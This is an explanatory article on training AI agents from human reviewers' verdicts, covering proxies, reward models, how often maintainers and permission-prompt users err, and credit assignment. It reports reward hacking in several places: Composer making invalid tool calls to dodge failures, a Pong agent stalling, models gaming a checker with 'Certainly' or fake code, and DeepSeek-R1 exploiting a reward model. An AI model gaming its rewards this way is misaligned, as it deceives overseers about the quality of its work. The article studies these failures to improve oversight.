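# Training AI agents on a human reviewer's judgments: direct verdicts, automated judges and the risk of learning a proxy

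## What a reviewer's verdict is and how it can train an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands, to finish a task. A computer can check the results of some tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software that has tests. Many tasks have no automatic check, or only a partial one, so a competent person usually has to judge the work. Developers can then train the agent to do more of what the reviewer accepted and less of what the reviewer rejected. The training can use the reviewer's decisions directly, or it can use a second model that predicts what the reviewer would have decided.

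A coding agent is working on a bug that a user reported in an open-source project. It reads the code, edits two files, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, reads the pull request and either merges it or refuses it. The *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent did and the results it got, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the error messages. The *policy* is the model behind the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action in each situation, and training changes this policy. The maintainer is the *reviewer*, and the recorded merge or refusal is the *verdict*. Scores and written corrections recorded by other reviewers are also verdicts.

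The *standard* is what the change has to achieve: fix the bug, break nothing else, and leave code that other people can maintain. It stays the same whether or not anyone checks the change correctly. A maintainer in a hurry can merge a change that fails the standard. A merge is therefore a *proxy*, something measurable that is rewarded in place of the standard and may not match it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes reviews of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four active maintainers of three software projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason for each refusal, such as a failure to solve the problem, damage to other code, or poor code quality. Among pull requests that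 had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, the maintainers would have refused about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Passing the tests was therefore also a proxy, and a looser one than the maintainers' approval. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so the figure is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do now.

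### How a verdict changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, repeatedly attempts a task. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. After many rounds of trial and error, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, without anyone having programmed that rule.

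With the coding agent, the reward could be 1 for an accepted change and 0 for a refused one. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the same bug and the maintainer accepts two. In the simplest form of training, everything the policy did in those two attempts becomes more likely, because a single reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which steps led to it. If both attempts happened to include a long, confident description of the change, such descriptions become more likely too. Over thousands of attempts, the effects of features that accompany success only by chance tend to average out, but the effect of a description that sways the maintainer does not, because it is rewarded every time it works.

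Supervised fine-tuning, the other common method, trains the model to reproduce examples of good work piece by piece. It needs someone who can supply them, whereas reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise good work when the policy produces it.

### From the standard to the policy

An *automated judge* is a model that scores the agent's work in the reviewer's place. A judge that outputs only a number is a *reward model*. Developers build the judge from the reviewer's past verdicts and then use it to score attempts that the reviewer never sees. This process goes from the standard to the verdict, then to the judge and finally to the policy, and information can be lost at each step.

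Even experts' verdicts can differ widely from the standard they are meant to apply. METR gave the maintainers in its study 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the changes about 90% of the way to something they would merge, so most of the disagreement was over small shortfalls. They also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, which may explain some of the refusals. In ordinary use, verdicts reflect even more factors that have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 pull requests by agents. Some rejections came from the agent's failures, some from the project's workflow, and some from decisions that no reviewer had explained. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers agents' attempts to fix performance problems.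 Projects where the agent was new accepted 37% of its fixes, while projects that had already merged 20 or more of its pull requests accepted 70%. Acceptance varied more with this history than with any property of the fix that the researchers measured, though agents may do better work in projects that keep using them.

A model can predict reviewers' verdicts without assessing the work. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted which pull requests maintainers would accept, using only information available at submission, before any reviewer had commented or any automatic check had reported. Their best models scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model predicts merges that do not happen or misses merges that do. A high F1 is easier to reach when most pull requests are merged. If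 maintainers merge 80% of them, a model that always predicts a merge scores about 0.89. Metadata and the clarity of the text were among the strongest predictors. Such a model could help maintainers sort their queue, but it would be dangerous as a judge for training, because an agent could raise its score by describing the same broken code more clearly.

Training a policy against a judge adds another difficulty, because training pushes the policy into situations that the judge's examples never covered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game Pong using a reward model fitted only to judgments gathered at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of what matters in the game, and the agent sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely.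 Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the policy earns high reward without meeting the reviewer's standard.

### With a judge and without one

*Direct training* uses the reviewer's own verdicts as the training signal, with no learned judge in between. This avoids the errors a learned judge would add, but the gap between standard and verdict remains, and the policy can still exploit the way developers turn verdicts into rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an example from the software company Cursor, which trains its coding agent Composer on how users respond to it. The developers had been discarding any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received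 a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Most systems use an automated judge anyway, because human verdicts take too much time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another to write plans for research experiments, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores gave their best results, a rise of 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. But it took on the order of 100,000 scored samples, and they describe it as "not practically tractable" for real language models. If a maintainer needed ten minutes for each verdict, 100,000 verdicts would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

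An automated judge can score the same number of attempts without anyone's attention, but how much the agent improves depends heavily on how closely the judge's verdicts match the expert's. When Ye and Benton used the small model itself as the judge, with the expert's instructions but no examples of the expert's verdicts, training recovered 8% of the possible gain on the stories and 39% on the plans before the expert's scores began to fall. With repeated fresh feedback from the expert, they could recover the whole gain on the plans using a tenth of the expert samples, though a tenth of 100,000 is still 10,000 verdicts.

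### A short history

Training on live human approval is older than language models. In the 2000s a few experimental systems used people's signals directly as reward, including Cobot, a software agent that lived in an online chat world. The agent in Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008) instead built a model of the human trainer's signals, already a simple automated judge, and chose whichever action the model predicted the trainer would reward most. In the follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), nine people trained agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. At least a quarter of these trainers could not program. By the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after hundreds or thousands of games.

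MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, returned to training agents directly on human feedback. One of them used a game controller to give a small wheeled robot +1, +4 or −1 as it moved, and taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. They also had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal, and all the participants eventually saw it make the same mediocre first move. On a scale from −50 to 50, those who had previously seen the dog behave badly gave that move 9.8 on average, while those who had previously seen it do an acceptable job gave it −18.3. People were rewarding improvement as well as quality, so a reviewer's verdict on an agent's tenth pull request may partly depend on how good the previous nine were.

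In the same year, Christiano and colleagues made learned reward models work on Atari games and simulated robots, which were much harder problems. Such systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to reward all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive". Instead, people compared pairs of one-to-two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per pair, and the reward model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. Human feedback covered less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, even though nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip by hand. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for a training run cost about $25.

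*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the language models that led to ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked sets of four to nine answers from the model. A reward model was trained on the rankings and then used for reinforcement learning on some 31,000 prompts whose answers no human had judged. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted.

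### What changed with agents

For InstructGPT, an episode was one prompt and one answer, which the reward model scored. Agents work for much longer. According to a page by the conference organiser AI Engineer on a 2025 talk about Composer, a single attempt in training could run to hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and hundreds of tool calls. A verdict on the result has to cover the whole attempt, but a maintainer who reads only the finished pull request sees a small part of it. Agents also act before anyone has judged them. A bad answer does little harm until somebody relies on it, but if an agent deletes a file on the way to a good fix, the file is already gone when the maintainer merges the fix, and the merge rewards the deletion along with the agent's other actions.

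Ouyang and colleagues had to hire people to produce verdicts, but users of coding tools now produce them as they work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing Tab, and Cursor trains the model on what they accept and reject. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extends this to users' replies and corrections and to the output of the agent's tools, so that an agent can improve "simply by being used". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues against using a judge for open-ended work, because a reward model can only compress what users want into a "static, lossy proxy" that a stronger policy will exploit. The paper proposes treating the users themselves as the check.

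When verdicts take no extra time to give, the argument that human review takes too much time is much weaker. But these verdicts are less informative. A programmer who presses Tab has looked at a suggestion only for a moment, and an edit may stay in a codebase because nobody has reread it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging complete outcomes. A maintainer's decision to merge a pull request is already a verdict of this kind, but at ten pull requests a day, one maintainer would need more than 27 years to supply the 100,000 samples that direct training took in Ye and Benton's experiments.

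## Testing whether the reviewer applies the standard

A developer who plans to train an agent on a maintainer's verdicts can first measure how often those verdicts are right. Two probabilities describe most of what matters: *a*, the probability that the maintainer accepts work that meets the standard, and *b*, the probability that the maintainer accepts work that fails it (a *false acceptance*). A perfect reviewer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A reviewer who accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so the verdicts carry no information about the work. The overall acceptance rate doesn't reveal either number, because a rate of 80% could come from a careful maintainer with a good agent or a careless maintainer with a bad one.

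### Planting work of known quality

The most direct way to estimate *a* and *b* is to plant pull requests of known quality in the maintainer's ordinary queue. A good one could be a fix that has run for a year without trouble, and a bad one could be the same fix without its handling of an edge case. The planted pull requests should look like the rest, and the maintainer should not know which they are. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data or managed people who did. Those who checked labels against known answers stressed that such checks will systematically miss problems if the test items are unrepresentative.

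The bad items should include defects that the automatic checks don't catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent to write single functions. Some functions had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, while others passed every check but broke a less obvious requirement. A developer who planted only the first kind would mostly test whether the reviewer looks at the check results. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people who oversaw a coding agent in a controlled study were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Expertise doesn't necessarily help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted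 messages to patients.

The proportion of bad items also affects the result, because people miss a larger share of whatever is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. Part of this effect was reasonable, because the students had been told the proportions and a doubtful case is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. Still, a developer who makes half of the test items bad will probably get too favourable an estimate of *b*. Keeping the real proportion is slow. If one pull request in ten is bad, the maintainer has to review about 1,000 to see 100 bad ones,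 and if they accept 20 of those 100, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

Telling reviewers how they did on the planted items changes how they judge. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a commercial labelling platform that mixed in images with known answers and gave labellers feedback on those. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when only 20% did. A developer who wants to know how a maintainer normally decides should therefore hold back the answers until the test is over. The same items can be used as practice if the goal is to improve the maintainer's verdicts.

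### Changes that had already been merged

METR's maintainer study included planted items that were supposed to be good: 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. It asked them to review as they normally would on GitHub, but to overlook missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes but not which ones.

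The maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for these changes is an imperfect estimate of *a*. The earlier decision to merge each change was also a verdict, often made by someone else after rounds of discussion, so the rate measures agreement with earlier maintainers more directly than it measures correctness. The maintainers also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. With only 47 changes, sampling error alone gives the acceptance rate a range of roughly 55% to 81%.

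METR used the 68% to correct the agents' scores. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR counted that as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Before the correction, the agents' pass rate on the automated tests was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which the maintainers would have merged their work. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, calculated as if the 68% were exact. If the 68% were instead 55% or 81%, the gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so there is a gap either way, but its size is less certain than the published error suggests. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the study can't show whether their results reflect a demanding project or a strict reviewer.

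The maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have refused all the others. To check this, METR also had them review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues. They accepted a failed change for only one issue, which METR treated as an error in the tests. If the tests were right, it was a false acceptance, which would put *b* at about 0.04. That is probably too low for ordinary review, because changes that fail tests tend to have more visible defects than changes that pass, and METR did not pick the 31 at random.

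The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models. Maintainers' personal judgment probably matters most when they assess code quality, so as agents stop making obvious mistakes, their rewards may depend more on who reviews them.

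METR lists other limits besides the missing automatic checks and the agents' single attempt at each task. It studied part of one benchmark with one agent setup, the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the merged changes. METR also tested whether seeing the same issue repeatedly made the maintainers stricter or more lenient. The chance of a merge rose by 1.6 percentage points with each later round of reviews, but the standard error was 3.7, so the rise cannot be distinguished from no change.

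### Repeating items and comparing reviewers

Often nobody knows the right answer for enough items to estimate *a* and *b*. A developer can still show the maintainer the same pull request twice, some weeks apart, and see whether the verdict changes. One person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said of checking one's own labels, "I don't know that that's ever been done." They cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported such a test.

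*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compares raters with each other and with themselves. Five people rated an agent's outputs, with five questions repeated to check each rater's consistency. On whether the agent had kept to the scope of its task, one rater marked 1 of 30 outputs as below target and another marked 13. They disagreed mainly because they read the rubric, the written list of criteria, differently. Repeated questions help to show whether such disagreement comes from noisy verdicts, where raters also contradict themselves, or from different standards that each rater applies consistently. In the second case, an agent trained on all their verdicts would learn some mixture of standards that nobody chose.

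Raw agreement can look high when most verdicts are the same. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of pull requests at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *VeeReview* (2026) describes raters who labelled 25 pull requests by how well each change was matched by something that verified it. The researchers had decided in advance to require a kappa of at least 0.61, but they got 0.154. For part of the material, one rater's labels followed whether the project had merged the pull request, although the raters had been instructed to judge something else. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five experts decided whether 18 reported defects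 in software specifications were genuine. Pairs of experts agreed 61% of the time, but kappa was only 0.13, partly because the experts disagreed about which behaviour of the old software the specification should keep.

Reviewers agree much more when they have something fixed to compare the work with. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged 150 automated checks that were supposed to enforce projects' rules for contributors. They agreed on 94% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72. They agreed most on questions they could settle against a quoted rule or a written test case, and disagreed mostly about whether a check applied to more situations than the rule did. The tasks in these studies were very different, so the comparison only suggests that it is better to give a maintainer written rules to cite than to ask for a general impression.

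Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, for instance if they all misread the instructions the same way. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence that labels are correct, and they point out that the remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. If a tired maintainer skipped a file, rest or feedback may help. If the project's guidelines don't say whether a new function needs documentation, the guidelines need another sentence. If the maintainer has to judge whether a change makes the program faster but has no timing data, more training won't help. The researchers also cite evidence that managers often treat disagreement as carelessness whatever its cause, and reject the annotators' work without paying them.

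### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who passes a test in the first week may not pass it after several hundred pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer inline comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the researchers didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have approved more because the work had improved.

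Planted defects give clearer evidence than review times of whether reviewers still apply the standard. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but a pull request may spend most of that time waiting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work gets more complex. Both checks require a record of the time spent reading. Planted defects don't change when the agent improves, so if reviewers approve more of the real work but still catch the same share of planted defects, the agent has probably improved, whereas a smaller share means the reviewers have become less attentive.

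Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on a smaller decision than a merge. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the command never ran, even if they approved it. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier, which now replaces most of these prompts by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers had refused.

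The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline could reflect differences between people with long and short sessions.

The comparison needs some caution, because Anthropic sells the product and the article announces that the classifier is becoming the default. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. People may be more careful with their own projects, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful too. Neither Anthropic's interest in the result nor the test setting seems likely to explain all of the difference between 13.6% and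 89%, but 13.6% should not be read as the catch rate of a maintainer reviewing a finished change.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people push back more when they judge a whole plan than when they judge a single command. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, even if they found no mistake in it.

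A classifier can also easily reach a high catch rate by blocking too much, and the August article gives no figure for how often this one blocks safe commands. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier works in two stages. The first, a fast filter, would on its own have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The second, slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags, which removes most of the false blocks but lets more bad actions through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

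### What an approval is worth

With these figures, we can calculate how much an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, so that 100,000 commands include 1,000 dangerous ones. Take *a* as 0.97, the rate at which users approve prompts in general, and *b* as 0.864, the rate at which the testers approved dangerous ones. Reviewers would then approve 864 dangerous commands and 96,030 safe ones. The dangerous share of approved commands would be 864 out of 96,894, or about 0.9%, compared with 1% before review. Refusals are slightly more informative, but 2,970 of the 3,106 refused commands would be safe.

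The table repeats the calculation for a tired reviewer and for the classifier. It combines figures from different groups of people and from two versions of the classifier, so only the large differences mean much.

| Reviewer | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Dangerous share of approved commands | Dangerous share of refused commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, whole study | 0.97 | 0.864 | 0.106 | 0.89% | 4.4% |
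| People, after 50 or more prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Classifier | 0.996 | 0.11 | 0.886 | 0.11% | 69% |

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote would lower the catch rate. If each reviewer independently catches a defect with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. With *p* = 0.136, the majority would catch only 5% of dangerous commands. Epping and colleagues saw the same effect in the blood-cell data. When cancerous cells were rare enough that individuals missed more than half of them, groups of seven missed even more. Letting any one of three reviewers block a command would raise the catch rate to 36%, but it would also raise the share of safe commands refused from 3% to about 9%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the gain would probably be smaller.

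### What reviewers' errors do to training

The same two probabilities determine what an agent can learn from the verdicts. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a refused one, and a share *q* of the agent's attempts is good. Good attempts earn *a* on average and bad ones earn *b*, so the average reward is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*

The *b* at the front doesn't affect training methods that compare several attempts at the same task, because it raises the expected reward of every attempt equally. The remaining term, *a* − *b*, is the advantage of a good attempt over a bad one, and it equals 1 with a perfect reviewer. If errors are equally likely on all good work and equally likely on all bad work, they shrink this advantage but don't give one kind of bad work a higher expected reward than another.

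A smaller advantage takes more verdicts to detect. With *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.864, the difference in average reward would reach twice its standard error after about 50 verdicts on good attempts and 50 on bad ones. After 50 prompts, when *b* has risen to 0.95, this would take almost 800 of each.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random errors affect training over time. In their simplified model, the probability *p* that an attempt is bad changes at the rate

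−*η*(*a* − *b*)*p*²(1 − *p*)² / *σ*

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *a* − *b* is positive as long as the agent produces both good and bad attempts, so the sign of *a* − *b* decides the direction. If the reviewer accepts good work more often than bad, bad attempts gradually disappear, only more slowly when the verdicts are noisier. If the reviewer accepts both equally often, the agent drifts without improving. If the reviewer prefers bad work, the agent gets worse. The researchers trained a small language model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the formula predicted.

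Other results fit the formula less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning. False acceptances also do more damage than false refusals when *a* − *b* is the same. When *a* − *b* was 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 if most errors were false refusals and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Almost all of this evidence comes from short problems with automatic checkers. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of errors made when checking agents' work.

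Errors that depend on some feature of the work behave differently. Suppose that a long, confident description makes the maintainer 10 percentage points more likely to accept a pull request, whether or not the code is right. If a share *s* of attempts has such a description, the average reward becomes

*b* + (*a* − *b*)*q* + 0.1*s*

The agent can now raise its reward by doing better work or by adding the description. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3, adding the description to every attempt earns the same as increasing the share of good work by 25 percentage points, and is probably much easier. If the maintainer gets tired and *a* − *b* falls to 0.2, adding it earns the same as a 50-point increase. Random errors don't create the incentive to add the description, but they make it stronger relative to the incentive to do good work.

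Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on a task where they always knew the right answer. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and changed the checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin mostly correct solutions with it, and their accuracy stopped improving too early. With "python", they learned to write imitation program code followed by a made-up result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

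The words had different effects because they usually appeared in attempts of different quality. Egashira and colleagues measured whether attempts containing a given phrase were better or worse than average before the phrase earned any reward. Frequent phrases found in worse attempts led to collapse, while those found in better attempts usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases found in worse attempts tended to disappear during training without doing harm. The checker's overall error rate predicted outcomes poorly. Training stalled when the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When it accepted only one of these two kinds of error, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse.

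False refusals were less harmful in these experiments, but they could still teach strange habits. One checker refused every correct answer written in English, which delayed learning until the Qwen model switched to Chinese. A maintainer who refuses good changes because their layout is unfamiliar could similarly teach an agent to avoid that layout, even where it would suit the project.

A test of a maintainer should therefore estimate *a* and *b* separately for different kinds of pull request. The developer can write two descriptions of the same broken fix, one short and plain and the other long and confident, and send each to a different group of maintainers, since one person would notice the repetition. Repeating this with a correct fix shows whether the description also affects verdicts on good work. The developer would need several hundred verdicts on each version to reliably detect a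 difference of 10 percentage points for just one feature.

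## Choosing what the reviewer judges and records

Even a careful maintainer can give verdicts that teach an agent very little. If the maintainer reads a finished pull request and closes it without comment, the developer gets a single verdict on what may have been sixty steps of work. The developer can get more information from the same maintainer by changing what the maintainer judges, when, and what the maintainer writes down. Most of these changes take more of the maintainer's time, and some introduce new errors.

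### A single step, a stretch of work or the result

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it and cites a setup in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns (each an action and the response to it) and 131,000 tokens per task. If the only reward comes at the end, a fatal mistake at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the 61 sensible turns that follow it.

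In principle, a developer can measure what a step contributed by restoring the project to its state just before the step, letting the agent continue from the action it took and from an alternative, and comparing how often each succeeds. Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if both branches start from the same state and run under the same conditions. A log of the work may not be enough, because if it leaves out something that influenced both the action and the result, a helpful action and a harmful one can leave identical logs. Restarting requires a separate verdict for every branch, so it suits automatic tests much better than a maintainer's review.

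The alternative is to ask people to judge the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic. Models that learned from final answers alone got about as many problems wrong (23.5%) as models that imitated human-written solutions (22.3%). Feedback on steps did reduce reasoning mistakes. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained with it made a reasoning mistake in 3.8%, compared with 12.4% for the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers. Training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers reduced the rate to 5.5%. That reward model's scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, though the researchers warn that this may be specific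 to the dataset.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues moved to harder mathematics and collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The labels stopped at the first wrong step. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking where it occurs takes little extra work. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, while a reward model trained on final answers scored 63.8%. The two models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. The researchers did not train a policy against either model, so the results don't show what a policy would have learned from them.

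Many developers of reasoning models nevertheless went back to judging final answers. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, attributes this to the fact that a final answer takes little work to check, while judgments of steps are subjective and inconsistent. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers tried step-level reward models early on and dropped them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether one was correct, and they concluded that having a model score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Their own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes reward hacking against a reward model for helpfulness, so judging larger units doesn't remove the problem.

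There is also a theoretical argument for final verdicts. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, if the data cover enough of the possible situations. That factor could matter a great deal for a maintainer's verdicts, because if it were the square of the number of steps, a 64-turn task would need about 4,000 times as many verdicts.

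Steps are harder to judge in agents' work than in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges rewarded only for their final judgment also got better at locating the first wrong step. On agent tasks the improvement was between 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points, less than in mathematics, because an agent can fail by leaving something out. If a coding agent never reproduces the bug, there may be no wrong step to mark. Some steps also look wrong but do no harm. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes 6,923 labelled moments from coding agents' work, in which some imperfect actions are labelled acceptable because the agent was already recovering from them.

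Developers can also reward stretches of work. *SWE-MILE* (2026) gives a coding agent credit for finding the relevant files and for fixing tests that had been failing. The reward at each step is the change in a weighted total of the two, so breaking a test and fixing it again earns nothing overall. This method requires knowing the relevant files and tests in advance. *Orchard* (2026) instead has a model read the whole trajectory and score how well the agent checked its own work, for example by writing a test that reproduces the bug, because a lucky fix can pass as well as a robust one. A maintainer could do something similar by giving separate verdicts on the diagnosis, the edit and the testing. Three verdicts would show where the agent failed much better than one, and the maintainer would not have to read 64 turns one by one.

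### Judging a step before or after its consequences

A maintainer can judge the agent's diagnosis immediately or wait to see whether the fix works. Waiting gives more information, and a developer can wait even longer, for instance to see whether the merged code is still there months later. But when training rewards earlier steps for later results, the agent can learn to use those earlier steps to make later checks easier to pass.

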